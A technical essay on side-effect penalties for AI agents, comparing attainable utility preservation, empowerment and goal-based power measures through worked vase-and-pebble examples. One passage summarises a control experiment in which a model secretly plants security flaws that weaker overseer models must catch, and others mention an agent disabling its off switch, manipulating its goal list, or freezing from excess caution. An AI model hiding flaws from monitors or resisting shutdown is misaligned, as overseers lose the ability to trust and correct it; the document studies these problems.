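Comparing the autoencoder with the random projection provides some of the most direct evidence that the choice of goal matters. The penalty had the same form in both cases, but the agent protected more green cells with the autoencoder goal. The difference may come from how easily the agent could learn the values rather than from what the goals covered. Turner and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder provides more structure. Neither version tests the uniform distribution from the gridworlds, because both tend to give similar images similar rewards.

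On the first task, Turner and colleagues also tried two, four and eight auxiliary rewards. One reward worked well, but more than two worked poorly. This surprised them, because in the gridworlds larger auxiliary sets had reduced side effects without hurting task performance. They had attributed the success of a single reward to correlation, since destroying a pattern lowers the attainable value of many rewards, and so probably of any given one. But correlation would make extra rewards redundant rather than harmful, and they left the result unexplained.

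In these runs, the autoencoder still compressed each image to one number, and the paper defines the auxiliary reward in that case as the number itself. Four auxiliary rewards would then be four copies of one goal, each with its own learned estimate of the values. If so, the poor results concern learning and do not test whether a wider variety of goals would help. In separate runs, the autoencoder produced 4, 16 or 64 numbers, and the reward was a random combination of them. These rewards were harder to learn and mostly led to more side effects.

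The size of the benefit is also uncertain. With the standard settings, side effects were 28 percent of PPO's in the main comparison but just over half of PPO's in these later runs on the same task. Results depended on which levels the generator produced, and agents in the main comparison were tested on the same levels they had trained on.

### Whose options the random goals protect

As in relative reachability, these values all measure what the agent itself can attain. *Towards a New Impact Measure* considers measuring what humanity can attain, but rejects that as too complicated and uses the agent's abilities as a proxy.

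The person in Damage is the closest thing to a bystander in the gridworld results, but the simulation gives that person no goals. AUP penalizes bumping into them because this removes a moving object from the world, which changes what the agent can attain. The same penalty would apply to a moving crate. SafeLife 1.0 has no tasks with other agents, so its green patterns can only stand in for things that somebody might value. The experiments support a claim about objects close to the agent, which it could later use or alter itself. A note added in 2021 to the blog post *Attainable Utility Preservation* similarly limits the optimism expressed there to one agent serving one person, and warns that effects on the other side of the world may not show up in the agent's values.

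Counting gains gives bystanders some protection when the agent's gain is their loss, as in Correction, where disabling the switch would take away people's ability to turn the agent off. Bystanders can also lose something while the agent's abilities stay the same, as when peanut residue kept an allergic cook out of the kitchen.

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) show that the proxy can fail badly. They based their gridworld on a Chinese story about Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. Their agent has to reach a destination and can smash vats on the way. If it steps into a vat, it is trapped for the rest of the episode. Like AUP, the penalty uses random rewards between 0 and 1, but it counts only decreases.

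In one level, a vat with a person inside stands on the shortest path. An agent with no penalty smashed the vat to take that path, which freed the person 98.7 percent of the time. With the penalty, the vat nearly always survived and the rescue rate fell to 0.3 percent. Tong and colleagues then added a second term that rewards the agent for raising the same random-reward values, looked up from the trapped person's position. The rescue rate rose to 99.8 percent. In a level without a trapped person, agents with both terms left 99.2 percent of the vats intact.

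The second term needs no information about the person's goals, because being stuck in a vat is bad for almost any goal they might have. The correlation hypothesis is strongest in this case. But the term assumes that the person has the same abilities as the agent, because the values come from the agent's experience of vats.

### Random rewards for the vase and the pebble

Suppose that each of the 200 states in the vase-and-pebble example gets an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. Without discounting, total reward grows forever, so the sensible measure is the average reward per step in the long run. The best policy is to go to the reachable state with the highest reward and stay there. If n states are reachable, the probability that all their rewards are below x is xⁿ, and the expected value of the highest is

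1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

| Shortcuts the robot takes | States still reachable | Expected best reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 | 0.995 | 0 |
| Breaks the vase | 100 | 0.990 | 0.005 |
| Glues the pebble | 2 | 0.667 | 0.33 |
| Both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.495 |

The penalty for gluing the pebble is now about 67 times the penalty for breaking the vase, up from about twice when every state was an equally weighted goal. Breaking the vase after gluing the pebble adds a penalty of 2/3 − 1/2, or about 0.17, which is 34 times the penalty for the same damage while the pebble can still move. AUP's scaling term would raise the 0.17 to 0.25, because so little attainable value is left by then.

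Losing half the states barely lowers the best reward the tenant can get, because with random rewards many other states are nearly as good as the best one. Half the time, the best of the 200 states is one with a broken vase, so breaking the vase doesn't lower that reward at all. Otherwise, the tenant has to settle for the best of the hundred broken-vase states, which is on average only about 0.01 worse. In general, losing half of n options lowers the best available reward by about 1/n on average. A goal that consists of a single state has no substitutes, which is why equal weights over states gave a penalty of 0.5 for the same damage.

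Real preferences about vases differ from randomly generated reward functions. A tenant who cares only about the vase has a reward of 1 in all hundred states where it is intact and 0 in the hundred where it is broken. If the vase breaks, this tenant gets no reward, whatever else is true of the state. The random procedure almost never produces such a function. The average reward over the hundred intact states is nearly always between 0.4 and 0.6, and so is the average over the hundred broken ones, so a random goal is close to indifferent about the vase itself.

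The example also suggests why five random functions could be enough in the gridworlds. The probability that breaking the vase leaves all five attainable values unchanged is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent. A penalty based on a handful of random goals will almost always include the loss, but it will still give the loss very little weight.

As before, each shortcut saves the robot 1 unit of reward. With only a vase in its way, the robot breaks it unless β is above about 203. With only a pebble in its way, it stops gluing once β is above about 3. The robot therefore spares pebbles but breaks vases when β is between about 3 and 203, compared with 1.01 to 2 under equal weights over states. These figures ignore discounting. In the published experiments, the attainable values also depended on how quickly the agent could reach good states, so an action could incur a penalty just for causing delay.

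### What later work changes

One remedy is to use less random goals. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to clean and then to make widgets, and using the values it has learned as the auxiliary set for a more ambitious task. In the flat, a single auxiliary reward for an intact vase gives a penalty of 1 for breaking it and 0 for gluing the pebble. But if the auxiliary set also includes four or more random functions, and every function has equal weight, the expected penalty is again larger for gluing the pebble than for breaking the vase.

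Later versions of AUP mostly change other parts of the method. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts it to agents that can't observe the whole state of the world. The penalty becomes one of five components of an agent's objective, ranked below obeying people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, and above the task. In the version for a single decision, the penalty is the average change in the expected values of some auxiliary functions, calculated from the agent's beliefs before and after it acts. These functions score the state itself rather than what the agent could attain from it. With random scores, the average penalty would be 1/3 for breaking the vase and zero for gluing the pebble in place, but it would also be 1/3 for harmlessly nudging the pebble. Nayebi's proofs don't require any particular auxiliary functions, so they offer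 little help in choosing which ones to use.

Overman and Bayati (2026) list three limitations of AUP in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. The agent has to compute the best attainable value for every auxiliary reward. (Successor features, which let one learned model supply values for many rewards, can reduce this computation.) AUP also has no principled way to set β, and it gives no guarantee about how often harm will occur.

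Their method replaces the attainable values with scores from a panel of overseers. An overseer can be a smaller AI model, a simple rule or anything else that gives an action a number. The penalty is the total difference between the scores for the proposed action and those for a safe default, and β changes after every decision:

new β = old β + η · (loss − α)

Here the loss is between 0 and 1 and measures the harm just done, α is the rate of harm that the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious after causing harm and less cautious after safe decisions. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss can't exceed α if the default action is always harmless and every other action has a positive penalty.

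They tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each one, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten overseers running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the solutions. When the system always picked the most thorough solution, 55 percent of its choices contained a planted flaw and 29 percent solved the problem. With α at 5 percent, 5.0 percent contained a flaw and 14.3 percent solved the problem. When it always picked the simplest solution, none of its choices contained a planted flaw and 12 percent solved the problem.

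Adjusting β in this way requires someone to recognize harm after it happens, and AUP was meant to work without that information. It also doesn't correct the relative sizes of the penalties. Overman and Bayati show that β prevents all harm once it reaches B/κ, where B is the most an agent can gain by departing from the default and κ is the smallest penalty for a harmful action. In the flat with random rewards, B is 1 and κ is the 0.005 penalty for breaking the vase, which again gives a β of about 203. At that setting the robot doesn't break the vase, but it would also give up 67 units of reward to avoid gluing a pebble.

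## Why equal weights overcount trivial and near-duplicate goals

In the flat, both equal weights over states and random reward functions penalized gluing a pebble more than breaking a vase. This happens because, when every state is an equally weighted goal, the penalty for permanently fixing a feature of the world at one value depends only on how many values that feature can take in the designer's description.

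### The cost of freezing one feature

Suppose that each state is a combination of independent features, such as the vase's condition and the pebble's place, and that every combination is reachable. One feature has k possible values, and the others have m combinations between them, so there are k × m states. If an action freezes the first feature at a single value, m states remain reachable. Without discounting, the penalty is

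(km − m) / km = 1 − 1/k

The number m cancels, so the penalty doesn't depend on the rest of the world or on what the feature means. The vase has two conditions, so the penalty for breaking it is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. The pebble has a hundred possible places, so the penalty for gluing it is 1 − 1/100, or 0.99. The first penalty of 2/4 in Krakovna and colleagues' two-vase room is another case where k is 2.

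Yes-or-no features always get the smallest penalty, because a feature needs at least two values to vary, even though many of the things people care about most are of this kind. Destroying a smoke alarm, which either works or doesn't, gets a penalty of 0.5, while jamming a three-speed fan gets 0.67.

Real features are not always independent. For example, killing a cat also rules out states in which it is alive and somewhere else. This can raise the penalty, but the increase depends on how many locations the designer listed for the cat.

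Gluing the pebble gets a large penalty because it removes many near-duplicate goals, which differ only in details no bystander cares about. To a tenant who cares only about the vase, the hundred states with an intact vase are a hundred copies of one goal. Gluing the pebble removes 99 copies, but the tenant loses nothing because one is left, whereas breaking the vase removes all hundred. The equal-weight penalty counts every lost copy, even when one is left.

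### How a trivial loss hides a serious one

When an action freezes a second feature, the shares of reachable states multiply. If the features have k₁ and k₂ values, the share left after both losses is 1/(k₁k₂), and the second loss adds

(1/k₁) · (1 − 1/k₂)

For the vase after the pebble, this is 1/100 of the usual 0.5, or the 0.005 found earlier. In this effect, called saturation, the first loss uses up nearly all of the possible penalty and leaves little for later ones.

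Saturation matters most when the trivial loss is part of the task. Suppose the tenant asks the robot to glue the pebble into a mosaic. With β at 3, the penalty for breaking the vase would normally be 1.5 units of reward, enough to make the robot take a detour that loses it 1 unit. Once the pebble is in the mosaic, the penalty for breaking the vase is only 0.015, so the robot takes the shortcut. The designer would have to raise β above 200 to protect the vase, and the robot would then refuse to make the mosaic unless the job was worth more than 198 units.

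Changing the baseline doesn't help by itself. If the designer compares each action with doing nothing for one step, breaking the vase after gluing the pebble still removes one state out of 200. Dividing the penalty by what is still attainable, as attainable utility preservation does, works better. Two states are reachable just before the vase breaks and one afterward, so the penalty is 0.5 again. This removes the saturation, but gluing the pebble still gets a penalty of 0.99, so it is still wrongly penalized more than breaking the vase.

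### The same vase under four descriptions

The number of values a feature has is partly the designer's choice. Suppose a description of the vase, without the pebble, includes I versions of the intact vase and B versions of the broken one, and anyone can turn one version into another of the same kind. The penalty for breaking the vase is then I / (I + B).

| What the description distinguishes | Intact versions | Broken versions | Cost of breaking the vase |
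|---|---|---|---|
| Intact or broken | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Also nine patterns of shards on the floor | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Also nine orientations of the intact vase | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Both the shard patterns and the orientations | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |

If a robot gets a better camera and starts to distinguish shard patterns, its penalty for the same accident falls to a fifth of what it was. The second row assumes that someone can sweep the shards from any pattern into any other. If the shards stuck where they fell, only one of the ten states would remain reachable, and the penalty for breaking the vase would be 0.9 instead of 0.1.

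The effect of equal weights depends on how the states are described, even though equal weights can seem like the neutral choice when nothing is known, an idea philosophers call the principle of indifference. If a description has one state in which a vase is intact and nine in which it is broken, equal weights put 90 percent of the weight on the vase being broken, even if nobody intended that.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) briefly raise this problem in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They want an AI agent to increase people's ability to attain many possible goals. They consider making each final state a goal but reject this partly because the resulting set of goals "would not behave well under world model refinements". A refinement splits one state into several more detailed ones, as when "broken" becomes nine shard patterns. They instead use sets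 of states as goals, so a single goal can cover all nine patterns.

### Empowerment has the same fault

Empowerment, the measure of a person's influence on later states, needs no list of goals, so it might seem to avoid the problem. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who introduced it in 2005, defined it as

E(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the sequence of actions the person takes from state s over a fixed number of steps, and S′ is the resulting state. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between them, the number of bits an observer learns about the actions by seeing the result. The maximum is over all probability distributions the person could use to choose A. If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can bring about.

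With enough steps, the tenant can bring about any of the flat's 200 states, which gives 7.64 bits of empowerment. Breaking the vase halves the number of reachable states and reduces empowerment by 1 bit. Gluing the pebble leaves two states and reduces it by 6.64 bits. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, breaking the vase still removes 1 bit after the robot has glued the pebble, so the penalty does not saturate. But the penalty for the pebble is more than six times the penalty for the vase, compared with about twice under equal weights.

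Heitzig and Potham consider a one-step world in which every outcome is a separate goal and the person acts perfectly rationally. They show that empowerment in this world can't exceed the logarithm of the effective number of goals the person can attain, and that it equals this logarithm when outcomes are certain. Using empowerment therefore doesn't avoid the choice of goals, because in such a world it amounts to counting every state as one goal.

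*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example of how badly this can turn out. A robot chooses what a person can control over the next three steps, without knowing which of four goals the person has. It can let the person operate seven switches that are irrelevant to all four goals, or it can freeze the switches and let the person go to whichever goal they want.

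| What the robot lets the person control | Possible histories | Empowerment | Goals the person can attain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switches | 8³ = 512 | 9 bits | none |
| The way to the goals | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 | 3.7 bits | all four |

This version of empowerment counts whole histories instead of final states. With the board, the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each of three steps, which gives 512 possible histories. With the goals, the person can go to one of four places at one of three times, or never go, which gives 13. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore gives the person the switches, and adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

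Equal weights over states lead to the same choice because, given enough time, the person can set seven switches in 128 ways, while the more useful option offers only five states, the start and the four goals.

The example is deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal and no detail was irrelevant. They ranked the 50 states of each environment by empowerment and by a measure that rises with the person's ability to attain goals. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.58, where 1 would mean they were identical, so irrelevant detail is not the only reason that influence and the ability to attain goals differ.

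### The bucket of water

A designer who describes the world more coarsely to avoid this overcounting still has to know what people want to choose the right level of detail, as the bucket example that Krakovna mentioned on AXRP shows.

In Stuart Armstrong's full version, a robot has to cross a shallow pool, and a bucket of water stands in front of it. The robot can cross fastest by kicking the bucket into the pool. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If people only want a bucketful of water, the robot can undo the damage by refilling the bucket from the pool. If someone prepared the salts for an industrial process, restoring them takes a lot of work. If the bucket holds the last bathwater of someone's dead husband, nothing can replace it.

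The robot does the same thing in all three cases, and neither way of describing the state gives the right answer in every case. If the description includes only the amount of water, there is no lasting penalty in any of them. Including individual molecules leads to a penalty in all three, because states with the original water in the bucket are no longer reachable.

Armstrong also considers a robot that always spares the bucket. But nearly every action does irreparable damage according to some conceivable preference, so a robot that avoided all such damage would never do anything. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued similarly in forum discussions that it is hard for a measure of side effects to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work.

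Krakovna shared Shah's doubt, but she didn't think independence from human values was important in itself. She was unsure whether a penalty that includes human preferences would be easier to design than an agent that learns human values in general. But she suggested that a reward function with a separate part for side effects might be easier for people to interpret.

The blog post *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* suggests that the designer may need to know less. It argues that people of all political, moral and cultural persuasions would tell a robot not to smash vases needlessly and not to worry about convection currents in the air. A designer could then rely on what nearly everyone agrees about and leave the rest of human values aside. That seems right for vases and air currents, but it helps less with the bucket, since what matters about the water depends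 on whose water it is.

### Testing the replies

Designers can respond to these objections without giving up states as goals. The simplest response is to adjust β, and four others change the penalty itself. Their effects on the flat depend on a few assumptions:

- **Discounting.** The discount factor γ is 0.9. Breaking the vase takes one step, and moving the pebble to any other place takes ten.
- **Partial credit.** The credit is e^(−δ), with a distance δ of 0.01 if only the pebble's place differs and about 5 if the vase's condition differs.
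- **A coarser description.** The designer leaves the pebble out.
- **Sampling from experience.** The designer draws goals from a record of past states, so common states get more weight. The vase is intact in 80 percent of the record, and the pebble is in its usual place in 90 percent, independently of the vase. The robot glues it there.

The last column of the table shows the cost of breaking the vase if the description also distinguishes nine shard patterns.

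| Method | Break the vase | Glue the pebble | Break the vase after gluing the pebble | Break the vase, with nine shard patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Discounting | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Partial credit | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Coarser description | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Sampling from experience | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.8 |

Changing the scaling coefficient β multiplies every penalty by the same factor, so it removes none of the faults. Lindner and colleagues describe what happens when a designer uses β to make up for a poor measure. In a world where small actions have large, unpredictable effects, almost anything the agent does changes the weather, so a high β stops it from acting at all. Lowering β lets it act, but if the measure can't tell an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane, the agent is also free to cause hurricanes.

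A SafeLife experiment by Turner and colleagues shows the first half of this problem. The agent became more cautious when they raised the final value of β from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher values it eventually stopped moving.

**Discounting.** If moving the pebble takes d steps, the two penalties are

breaking the vase: (1 + 99γᵈ) / 200

gluing the pebble: 99γᵈ(1 + γ) / 200

Breaking the vase is penalized more than gluing the pebble only if γᵈ⁺¹ is below 1/99. With γ at 0.9, moving the pebble would have to take more than 42 steps, and with γ at 0.99, more than 456. By then the penalty for breaking the vase has fallen to about 0.01, because discounting has removed nearly all the value of the goals that involve moving the pebble, including those with an intact vase. Saturation also remains, since breaking the vase after the robot glues the pebble adds exactly 1/200 to the penalty, whatever γ is.

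Discounting makes more sense for damage that someone can repair, since the penalty then grows with repair time. People often value things that are slow to replace, like the industrial salt mixture, but it would take just as long to replace if nobody needed it.

The partial-credit variant corrects the order of the penalties and nearly eliminates saturation. A tenant with a glued pebble can still reach a state very close to each of the lost ones, so those losses almost vanish. But this works only because the assumed distances are already small for a moved pebble and large for a broken vase.

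Even a good distance measure doesn't correct the last column, because the nine shard patterns still make up nine of the ten goals, however close they are to one another. All nine are reachable after the vase breaks. Partial credit reduces the penalty for losing one of several near-duplicates, but it doesn't reduce their combined weight.

Leaving the pebble out of the description removes the penalty for gluing it, but describing it in less detail only reduces the penalty. If the flat has four rooms and the description includes only which room the pebble is in, the penalty for gluing it is 0.75, still more than for breaking the vase. By the 1 − 1/k formula, freezing any feature that remains in the description incurs a penalty of at least 0.5. The designer also has to deal with each irrelevant detail separately, and leaving out the pebble does nothing about the shards.

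Limiting what the agent can perceive is a risky way to get a coarse description. A robot that can't detect the air in a room won't try to preserve the air currents, but it won't notice a gas leak either. Lindner and colleagues add that unpredictable effects can show up even in coarse features, such as whether it is raining. They also argue that an advanced agent may benefit from changing its own features to make better predictions, in which case the designer no longer controls how detailed those features are.

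An agent could instead learn a description from experience. In SafeLife, which partially tests this idea, an autoencoder's summary of the screen worked better than a random projection on most tasks. The detail needed in the summary depended on how varied the levels were. With a one-number summary, the agent earned less task reward as the number of levels grew, and Turner and colleagues suspect that one number couldn't describe them all. When every episode used a new level, a 16-number summary showed the potential to reduce side effects considerably without lowering task reward.

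These results support using learned descriptions to make the problem manageable, but they don't show that the descriptions capture what matters to people. An autoencoder keeps whatever information helps it reconstruct an image, so in a household it might keep information about a large rug and omit a small smoke alarm.

Sampling a few states uniformly at random as goals saves computation, but on average it gives the same penalties as using all of them, with the same faults. Restricting the goals to states the agent has visited changes the penalties. In their gridworld experiments, Krakovna and colleagues estimated reachability only from the states and moves the agent had encountered. Any state it had never visited counted as unreachable from everywhere else, so losing access to that state added nothing to the penalty.

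Weighting visited states in proportion to how often they occurred is the only method in the table that does well in every column. If the vase was broken in 20 percent of the record, the nine shard patterns share that 20 percent, and the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.8 however finely the designer divides the broken states. The method loses this advantage if the designer counts each visited state once, because nine shard patterns then get nine times the weight of one.

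The good numbers also depend on who produced the record. Suppose the robot produces it by acting at random for 1,000 steps, breaks the vase after 50, and pushes the pebble all over the flat. The vase is intact in only 5 percent of the record, so the penalty for breaking it is 0.05, while the penalty for gluing the pebble is about 0.99. Random exploration gives the least weight to the states that are easiest to destroy. A penalty based on a record of the tenant's daily life would protect the vase much better, but only because that record contains evidence of how the tenant keeps the flat.

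## Grouping goals so that duplicates do not count twice

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that human goals are few and coarse compared with the states of the world. In their example, someone who wants a clean room doesn't care where each speck of dust ends up. A designer can capture this coarseness by defining each goal as an event, which is a set of states that all count as success. In the flat, the event "the vase is intact" contains 100 of the 200 states, and the tenant attains it by reaching any of them.

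Near-duplicate states inside an event no longer count separately. Gluing the pebble leaves this event attainable, while breaking the vase doesn't. Assigning weights to events also keeps the penalty the same when the description becomes more detailed. If a better camera distinguishes nine shard patterns, the event "the vase is broken" contains more states, but with equal weight on "intact" and "broken", the penalty for breaking the vase is still 0.5. When every state was a separate goal, the same change cut the penalty to 0.1.

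The designer must still decide which events to include. Including all of them would not be neutral, because the flat's 200 states form 2²⁰⁰ − 1 possible events, and most contain about half of the states in no particular pattern. An action makes an event unattainable only if it rules out every state in the event. With equal weights, the penalty for gluing the pebble would therefore be about 2¹⁹⁸/2²⁰⁰, or 0.25, and the penalty for breaking the vase would be about 2¹⁰⁰/2²⁰⁰, which is practically zero.

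### Other agents' goals in classical planning

In classical planning, a program searches for a sequence of actions that makes a stated goal true. A state is a list of the facts that hold, and a goal names only the facts that matter, so every goal is an event. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) uses such goals to describe what other agents might want.

The method starts with a list of pairs, each with a goal and an agent who might pursue it. A plan has a goal side effect if that agent could have achieved the goal before the plan, using its own actions, but can't afterward. The plan's score is the total weight of the pairs for which this happens, and lower scores are better. This is the general formula with values of 0 or 1 and the starting state as the baseline.

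In the main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every cell it crosses. Animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. If every goal has a weight of 1, the direct route scores 3 because it blocks all three goals. The truck can clean at most three cells, which is enough to reduce the score to 1.

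The example also shows how grouping affects the choice of plan. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)* (Klassen and McIlraith, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, simply counts the goals that remain achievable. One cleaning plan leaves the beaver both the tree and the wood but blocks the raccoon. A second plan leaves the beaver the tree and the raccoon the fountain. Each preserves two of the three goals, so they tie. If the designer instead treats "the beaver reaches the tree or the wood" as one goal, only the second plan preserves every goal.

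If the weights are the probabilities that each goal comes next, the best plan is the one most likely to leave the next agent unharmed. The weights can also express how important each goal is, to preserve people's freedom to choose goals they will probably never pursue.

Klassen and colleagues compared this approach with a planner that minimizes the number of changed facts, whatever the facts are about. In the truck example, that planner reduced the number of changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three goals. In a problem called floortile-a, it reduced the number from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that ordinary planning, which ignores side effects, had left achievable. The planner that preserved goals blocked one goal in the truck example and none in the other 11 problems.

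Those results depend on the planner having the right list of goals, and the list for each problem contained only two to four. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting some goals could do more damage to others that nobody thought to list.

### Power as an effective number of goals

Heitzig and Potham, whose robot tries to increase people's power, also use events as goals. Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives their measure of power from axioms.

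The only condition on the set of goals is coverage, meaning every state must belong to at least one event. A person then always attains at least one goal, so power cannot fall below zero. Coverage barely restricts how finely the goals are divided. In the flat, a list of all 200 single states satisfies it, and so does a list containing only "the vase is intact" and "the vase is broken". Even a single event that contains every state satisfies it.

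The next step is a person's goal-attainment capability C(s, g), which is the discounted probability of attaining event g from state s:

C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g

C(s, g) = 0 if everything ends in s and s is not in g

C(s, g) = γ · E[ C(s′, g) ] otherwise

The expectation E averages over the possible next states s′, given how the person would probably act to pursue g and how everyone else, including the robot, would act. Attainable value assumes the best possible policy, whereas C allows for habits and mistakes. Several formulas satisfy the axioms for C, and Heitzig and Potham choose ordinary discounting because it is the simplest.

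A person's individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over the goals on the list, and the exponent ζ is greater than 1. Someone who can bring about any of eight events with certainty has log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of power.

Extra options can reduce power if they lead to more mistakes. Suppose a person faces k options and picks the intended one with probability eᵇ/(eᵇ + k − 1), where a higher b means fewer mistakes. Power is then highest at about (eᵇ − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is about 19 if b is 3 and ζ is 2.

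### Which axioms force the formula

Each group of axioms determines one part of the formula for I.

| Requirement | What it forces |
|---|---|
| Power depends on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are (neutrality). It rises continuously with each capability. Goals that are equally attainable in two states don't affect which state ranks higher. Adding an unattainable goal changes nothing. | A sum of f(C) over the goals, with the same function f for each, inside some increasing function |
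| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. | f curves upward |
| Discounting every capability by the same factor doesn't change which state ranks higher. | f(C) is proportional to C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| If two situations don't affect each other, and each goal combines one event from each, their powers add up. | The logarithm |

The upward curve makes reliable options count for more. When ζ is 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives a sum of 2, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives 4 × (1/2)², or 1. Heitzig and Potham prefer a ζ of 2 partly for its symmetry. At that value, a person with full control over k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power, and a person with no influence over which of the k outcomes randomly occurs has −log₂ k bits.

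Neutrality has the greatest effect on the goal distribution. The other requirements in the first row would on their own allow a different function for each goal, such as C^ζ multiplied by a weight. Under neutrality, someone who can have a working smoke alarm but not a fan at medium speed has as much power as someone in the opposite position. Because every goal on the list counts equally, a goal that the designer splits into ten variants counts ten times. Neutrality seems reasonable for a robot that knows nothing about what people want, but the designer still chooses the weights implicitly by deciding what goes on the list.

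Heitzig and Potham suggest that a learned prior over goals could replace the equal sum, and they try unequal weights in one worked example. In it, a robot divides money between two people, who can spend each unit to set one yes-or-no feature of the world as they like. Each goal is a set of desired settings for some number of features. An equal split is best if all goals have equal weight, and it remains best if goals with more features have less weight or much more weight. This is reassuring about fairness between people with identical lists of goals, but it doesn't help a robot choose between losing a vase and losing a pebble, because those losses affect different goals.

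### What the logarithm fixes

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* mentions using power as a constraint, for example by forbidding a robot to let people's long-term power fall. A designer could also use a drop in power as a side-effect penalty:

penalty = I(baseline) − I(current)

This takes the logarithm of a total, so it isn't a weighted sum of separate losses like the general formula.

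This penalty equals the drop in empowerment if each of the flat's 200 states is a goal, the tenant makes no mistakes and there is no discounting. The penalty is 1 bit for breaking the vase, whether before or after the robot glues the pebble, and about 6.6 bits for gluing the pebble.

The logarithm therefore removes saturation. In the mosaic example, a β just above 1 now protects the vase, whereas before it had to be above 200. The robot makes the mosaic if the job is worth more than about 6.6 units, down from 198.

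The two penalties are still in the wrong order. If each shortcut saves the robot 1 unit, then for any β between about 0.15 and 1, the robot breaks vases but leaves pebbles alone.

### The key-and-door experiment

Heitzig and Potham tested their approach in a small gridworld with one robot and one simulated human. The human wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door that only the robot could open. The robot didn't know the human's goal. Its list of possible goals had one entry for each open cell, which was for the human to reach that cell.

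In training, the robot first learned a model of how the human would pursue each possible goal. It then learned its own behavior, with a reward based only on the human's power. The discount factors were 0.99 and ζ was 2. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way so the human could pass.

The choice of goals helps explain this result. Each goal specifies just where the human is, so the positions of the key and the robot matter only if they affect where the human can go. If every full state had been a goal, the robot would also have counted arrangements of the key that made no difference to the human. Heitzig and Potham did not test that list or any other alternative. The experiment shows that a robot can be helpful without knowing which goal on a sensible list is the real one. It doesn't test what happens with a poor list, and it doesn't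 test a side-effect penalty, because the robot was rewarded for increasing power.

### Doing without a separate list

In an appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a separate list of goals can distort the measure, by mistake or through manipulation. Some goals come in many more variations than others, and some are much broader. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot that maximizes power can manipulate the choice of goals. If it had any influence over the list, it could, for example, add variations of goals that are already easy to attain.

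The appendix proposes deriving the goals automatically from the robot's model of the world by making every single state a goal. If no two paths lead to the same state, power then has a simple recursive form:

2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ · Σ P(s′)^ζ · 2^I(s′)

Here P(s′) is the probability that the person reaches the next state s′ when trying to. The 1 is the term for the current state, which the person has already attained. The formula still works if several paths can lead to the same state, but each goal is then a possible continuation of the current history. The formula also saves computation, because the robot no longer has to add up a separate list of goals.

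This prevents anyone from padding the list, but it brings back the near-duplicates.

The earlier choice between seven useless switches and four places a person might want to go shows how serious this problem is. Without discounting, the recursive formula counts 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 histories for the switches (including unfinished ones), which is 9.2 bits. If reaching one of the four places ends the episode, the formula counts only 1 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 16 histories for the places, which is 4 bits. A robot that used this formula would therefore choose the switches, as would one that maximizes empowerment.

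### Three ways to group the goals in the flat

We can return to an explicit list to see how much the grouping matters. Suppose each event in the flat concerns only one object. The vase has two events (intact or broken) and the pebble has 100 (one for each place), which makes 102 in total. All are attainable at first. Breaking the vase makes one event unattainable, and gluing the pebble makes 99 unattainable.

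The designer uses the general formula without a logarithm and groups the events in one of three ways:

- All 102 events get equal weight.
- Each object gets half the weight, which its events share equally. Each vase event then has a weight of 0.25, and each pebble event 0.005.
- All the pebble events merge into one, "the pebble is somewhere". No action can make this unattainable, so the designer drops it and gives each vase event a weight of 0.5.

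As before, each shortcut saves the robot 1 unit of reward.

| Grouping | Cost of breaking the vase | Cost of gluing the pebble | β needed to protect the vase | β needed to protect the pebble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All events equal | 0.01 | 0.97 | 102 | 1.03 |
| Half the weight on each object | 0.25 | 0.495 | 4 | 2.02 |
| Pebble places merged | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | no β is enough |

The rows differ only in how the goals are grouped. The world, the robot's abilities and the penalty formula stay the same, yet the penalty for gluing the pebble ranges from about a hundred times the penalty for breaking the vase down to zero. Choosing a grouping is therefore a value judgment, because a designer who merges the pebble's places has decided that nobody cares where the pebble is.

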